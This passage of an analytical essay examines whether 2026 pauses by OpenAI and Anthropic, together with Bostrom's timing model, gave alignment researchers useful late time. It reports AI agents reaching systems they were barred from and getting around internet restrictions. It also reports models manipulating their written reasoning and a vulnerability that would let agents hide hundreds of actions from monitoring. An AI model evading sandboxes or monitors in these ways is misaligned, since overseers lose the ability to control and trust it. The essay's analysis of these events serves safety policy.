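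Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seemed to be getting stronger. If that is right, the final period before transformative AI was not yet shrinking to weeks when they wrote in September 2026. It could still become much shorter if the loops become strong enough, and developers who track only how much code their agents write might get little warning.

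Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might become better at improving their scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming better at the wider range of tasks people value. Cotra worried about a similar ordering of capabilities. Alignment would still benefit where it has its own benchmarks, as it does for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but people would have to do most of the remaining research.

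## 2026: Whether pauses bought usable late time

To preserve late time, someone must pause development at the right moment and still be able to do good alignment research during the pause. Before 2026, people could only speculate about both conditions. Early that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a model of when to pause and for how long, and between July and October, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work on frontier models.

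### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposed that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, launching at once lengthens the average life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

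People can also launch AGI later, which gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but about one person in forty dies each year in the meantime. Bostrom first assumed that research lowers the risk at a steady rate, then let the rate change from one phase to the next. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Researchers make moderate progress in this phase because they don't yet have the systems that matter most. Phase 2 is a deliberate delay between that point and full deployment. Progress is very fast at first, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their research, and then slows as they run out of easy improvements.

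The table shows one of his eight scenarios. The first three columns are his assumptions, and the last two follow from them.

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year | Fall in risk per month | Waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | 0.4% | (no launch possible) |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% | 8% |
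| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Phase 2d | No limit | 2% | 0.2% | 55% |

The last column uses the simplest version of the model, in which a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. Waiting a little longer is then worthwhile roughly when

λ × p > (1 − p)/40

Here p is the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and λ is the rate at which research reduces that chance (about 1.2 a year in Phase 2a). The left side is what people gain by waiting, and the right side is what they lose, the one-in-forty yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded.

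A month at the start of Phase 2 removes about 22 times as much of the remaining risk as a month in Phase 1, which is close to the multiplier of 20 in the earlier example. But Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, so the model shows what follows from the marginal-value claim and is not evidence for it. The model also includes a decline that the simpler calculations left out. The advantage over Phase 1 falls to between five and six times after 3.6 months and is gone after 16 months.

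The best pauses are therefore fairly short, and Bostrom summarised his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Using fuller assumptions, which also discount later years of life, he found that the best pause in this scenario is zero if the risk at the start of Phase 1 is 1 per cent, 3.6 months if it is 5 per cent, 9.4 months at 20 per cent and 1.3 years at 50 per cent.

Even the best pause by this standard can end in a very dangerous launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the five years of Phase 1 reduce it to about 39 per cent and the pause to about 20 per cent. Bostrom accepts a one-in-five chance of killing everyone because he judges timing only by the interests of people now alive, who keep dying while they wait. If other causes of death became very rare once AGI was ready, the best pause in the same case would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Someone who also counts future generations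 would probably want to wait much longer. Bostrom left that perspective for later work and said his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

He also considered a scenario in which people could shorten Phase 1. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to skip all five years, have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This strategy of getting close to dangerous AI and then stopping depends on the assumption, made in all eight scenarios, that safety progress in Phase 2a is equally fast whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. Many of the people discussed so far would reject that assumption. In the multiplicative model, skipping the preparation would make Phase 2a less productive, so the best plan might keep much of Phase 1.

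If researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can run safety tests, a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results works better than a fixed launch date. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent.

Bostrom found it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, since the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But he thought current leads were only a few months. He also warned that pausing too early may look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause again.

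### OpenAI's August halt

The 2026 pauses came at an earlier stage than Bostrom's and had a narrower purpose. AI agents had reached computer systems they were not supposed to reach, and the companies needed to secure the places where they trained and tested the agents.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to an incident in July. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately. It also halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according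 to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so capabilities research never stopped completely. Researchers could also improve the large run while it was paused, which may have recovered some of the lost time. The halt therefore probably added less than two weeks of late time, even if crunch time had already begun.

Some AI labour remained available for alignment. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work is from mid-August, when the largest run was still on hold. Much of the research involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, had to wait for more secure computing environments, but OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first.

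That order matters a great deal if AI labour is very productive. Suppose a developer switches off all its agents, turns those doing alignment research back on after two weeks, and keeps capabilities research halted for another ten. If AI makes alignment research eight times as fast, the halt allows the equivalent of 82 weeks of alignment research at human speed, two from the first two weeks and 80 from the next ten. If the developer restarts everything after two weeks, the halt allows only two weeks of such work.

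Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that the slowdown had also redirected many researchers and a significant amount of computing power to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. He gave no figures in that account, so it is hard to judge the move against Cotra's worry that companies would never switch enough labour. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watches. If monitoring draws on the same computing budget, a developer can run about a sixth fewer agents. This slows both capabilities and alignment research, but without monitoring people might have no safe way to use the agents at all.

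Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping, but that they might now release models on different schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

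### The September halt

OpenAI stopped much more in September. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI ended the training run involved. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, so the halt covered agents doing research as well as models still in training. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test its defences further. It set no restart date.

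OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The wider halt may have been shorter, since OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first.

During the pause, customers could still use ChatGPT and pay to run OpenAI's released models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). Alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits therefore kept their usual AI help, while OpenAI's own researchers temporarily lost the agents built on its strongest models. A future pause might hurt outside researchers more than this one did, because a developer that distrusts its best system would probably stop selling it too.

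OpenAI used the time mainly to improve security. It needed AI labour to find out whether using more of it was safe, so teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. These agents may have run on weaker models that the halt did not cover, or OpenAI may have made an exception for them.

The two halts total about 25 days. If a company had only the one-month lead that Cotra expected, stopping all capabilities research for that long would use up most of it. Developers acting together could pause for longer. SmarterX, an AI education company, estimates a delay of 6 to 12 months before equally powerful open-source models appear, and 25 days is 7 to 14 per cent of that.

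### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic's pause was narrower. Beijing Business Today reported that the company froze some of its reinforcement learning environments for frontier models and suspended non-essential training. Anthropic said the pause in its higher-risk environments lasted several weeks. Other training continued, which fits its earlier statement that its most capable models did not need to stop. Its models remained available for alignment research outside the affected environments.

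Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, half the forum user's earlier estimate of 300 alignment researchers. But these engineers worked on securing systems and keeping them running, not on how to make a model pursue the right goals. A company can probably move engineers to security within weeks because their skills carry over. Byrnes's warning about late hiring applies more to alignment research.

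### A halt that removes AI labour

A pause is supposed to give alignment researchers more time with very productive AI systems. If a developer pauses because nobody can safely run those systems, it may have to switch them off, and researchers would spend the extra time without AI help. Finnveden's coalition pause avoids this only if developers can still trust their AI systems enough to use them.

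The cost depends on how productive the systems are. If a halt lasts d days, AI speeds up alignment research a times, and a share u of the AI labour remains available, researchers do this many days of work at human speed:

d × (1 + u × (a − 1))

For an 11-day halt, the results are:

| Alignment speed-up | All AI labour available | Half available | None available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 17 days | 14 days | 11 days |
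| 4 times | 44 days | 28 days | 11 days |
| 8 times | 88 days | 50 days | 11 days |
| 20 times | 220 days | 116 days | 11 days |

The first row uses Redwood Research's rough estimate of how much Mythos sped up Anthropic's staff. If alignment research at OpenAI had a similar speed-up, halting every agent for 11 days lost only about 6 days of work. At a speed-up of 20, the same halt would lose 209 days. The loss is therefore greatest when the speed-up is large, which is also what makes a late month so valuable.

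OpenAI's September halt covered only the most capable models, and only their use with tools. Researchers could in principle still use those models without tools, mostly for conceptual work such as suggesting ideas or criticising a draft. They could not use the models to run experiments like those in the ten-failure study, which are the kind of research Carlsmith wanted to automate first.

Developers have some ways around the problem. They can keep using an older model that they trust, if it is good enough. They can restore alignment work first, as OpenAI did in August. Or they can secure their systems before crunch time, so that they don't have to switch them off when each day is worth far more. This last option is the best argument for the halts of 2026. The halts preserved very little late time directly, but if the repairs prevent one 11-day shutdown when AI speeds up alignment work 20-fold,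 they save more than half a year of work at the normal pace.

It is less clear whether the repairs will last. OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, but an agent found a gap in September. More capable models will probably find flaws that current ones miss, so developers may have to repeat some of the work with each generation.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a further reason to worry about pausing in *An Alien Mind*. He argued that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. He also thought researchers were unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise (apply what they learned in training to new situations) without help from more powerful AI. If so, researchers who stop at one level of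 capability may run out of useful work, much as Bostrom assumed. Pachocki's employer benefits from building more powerful AI, which is some reason for caution about this argument, although he also called for slowing down in the same essay.

He also reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on its models' written reasoning to see what they were doing. Newer models can do more without reasoning in writing, and they are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. This complicates the idea that a later pause is always better. Suppose AI first makes research four times as fast, when people can check three-quarters of the results, and later eight times as fast, when they can check only a quarter. A one-month pause then yields three months of usable research at the earlier point and two at the later one.

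### Proposals to slow down

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. SmarterX counted more than 1,300 employees among the signers. The letter's proposal is close to Mau's advice to prepare for a delay at the end without using up anyone's lead now.

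Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted "an extra year or two", about fifteen to thirty times as long as OpenAI's two halts combined. If AI kept alignment research at only 1.55 times normal speed, the extra time would allow about 19 to 37 months of work at human speed. At four times normal speed, it would allow four to eight years.

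Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Outside evaluators could help a company see when it should stop and make it harder to hide a reason for stopping, but they do not add time. The extra year depends mostly on coordination, which no company can provide alone.

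Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This resembles Bostrom's result about testing, and the conditions OpenAI set for restarting in September were a small example of this approach. A standard can be more useful than a date because the length of the delay then depends on what researchers find. But it can fail if commercial pressure leads a company to decide too easily that it has met its own standard. Pachocki wanted widely mandated standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until these existed.

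Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. If Meta kept going, the other companies could pause only until it caught up. President Trump opposed slowing AI and promised never to "stifle" it. The letter had asked governments for help, but Trump's position makes the United States less likely to require companies to slow down.

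### After the restart

OpenAI announced the end of its September halt on 23 October, more than three weeks after resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company's models now had to work without internet access. An agent without internet access can still run experiments inside OpenAI's systems, but it may need stored copies of papers and software it could previously look up. For most alignment experiments, this is probably a small loss compared with having no agent.

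A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. If an agent can hide hundreds of actions, people cannot safely rely on monitoring when they decide how much alignment research to give it. The next halt may therefore depend on whether outsiders can check such fixes before a more capable model finds a way around them.
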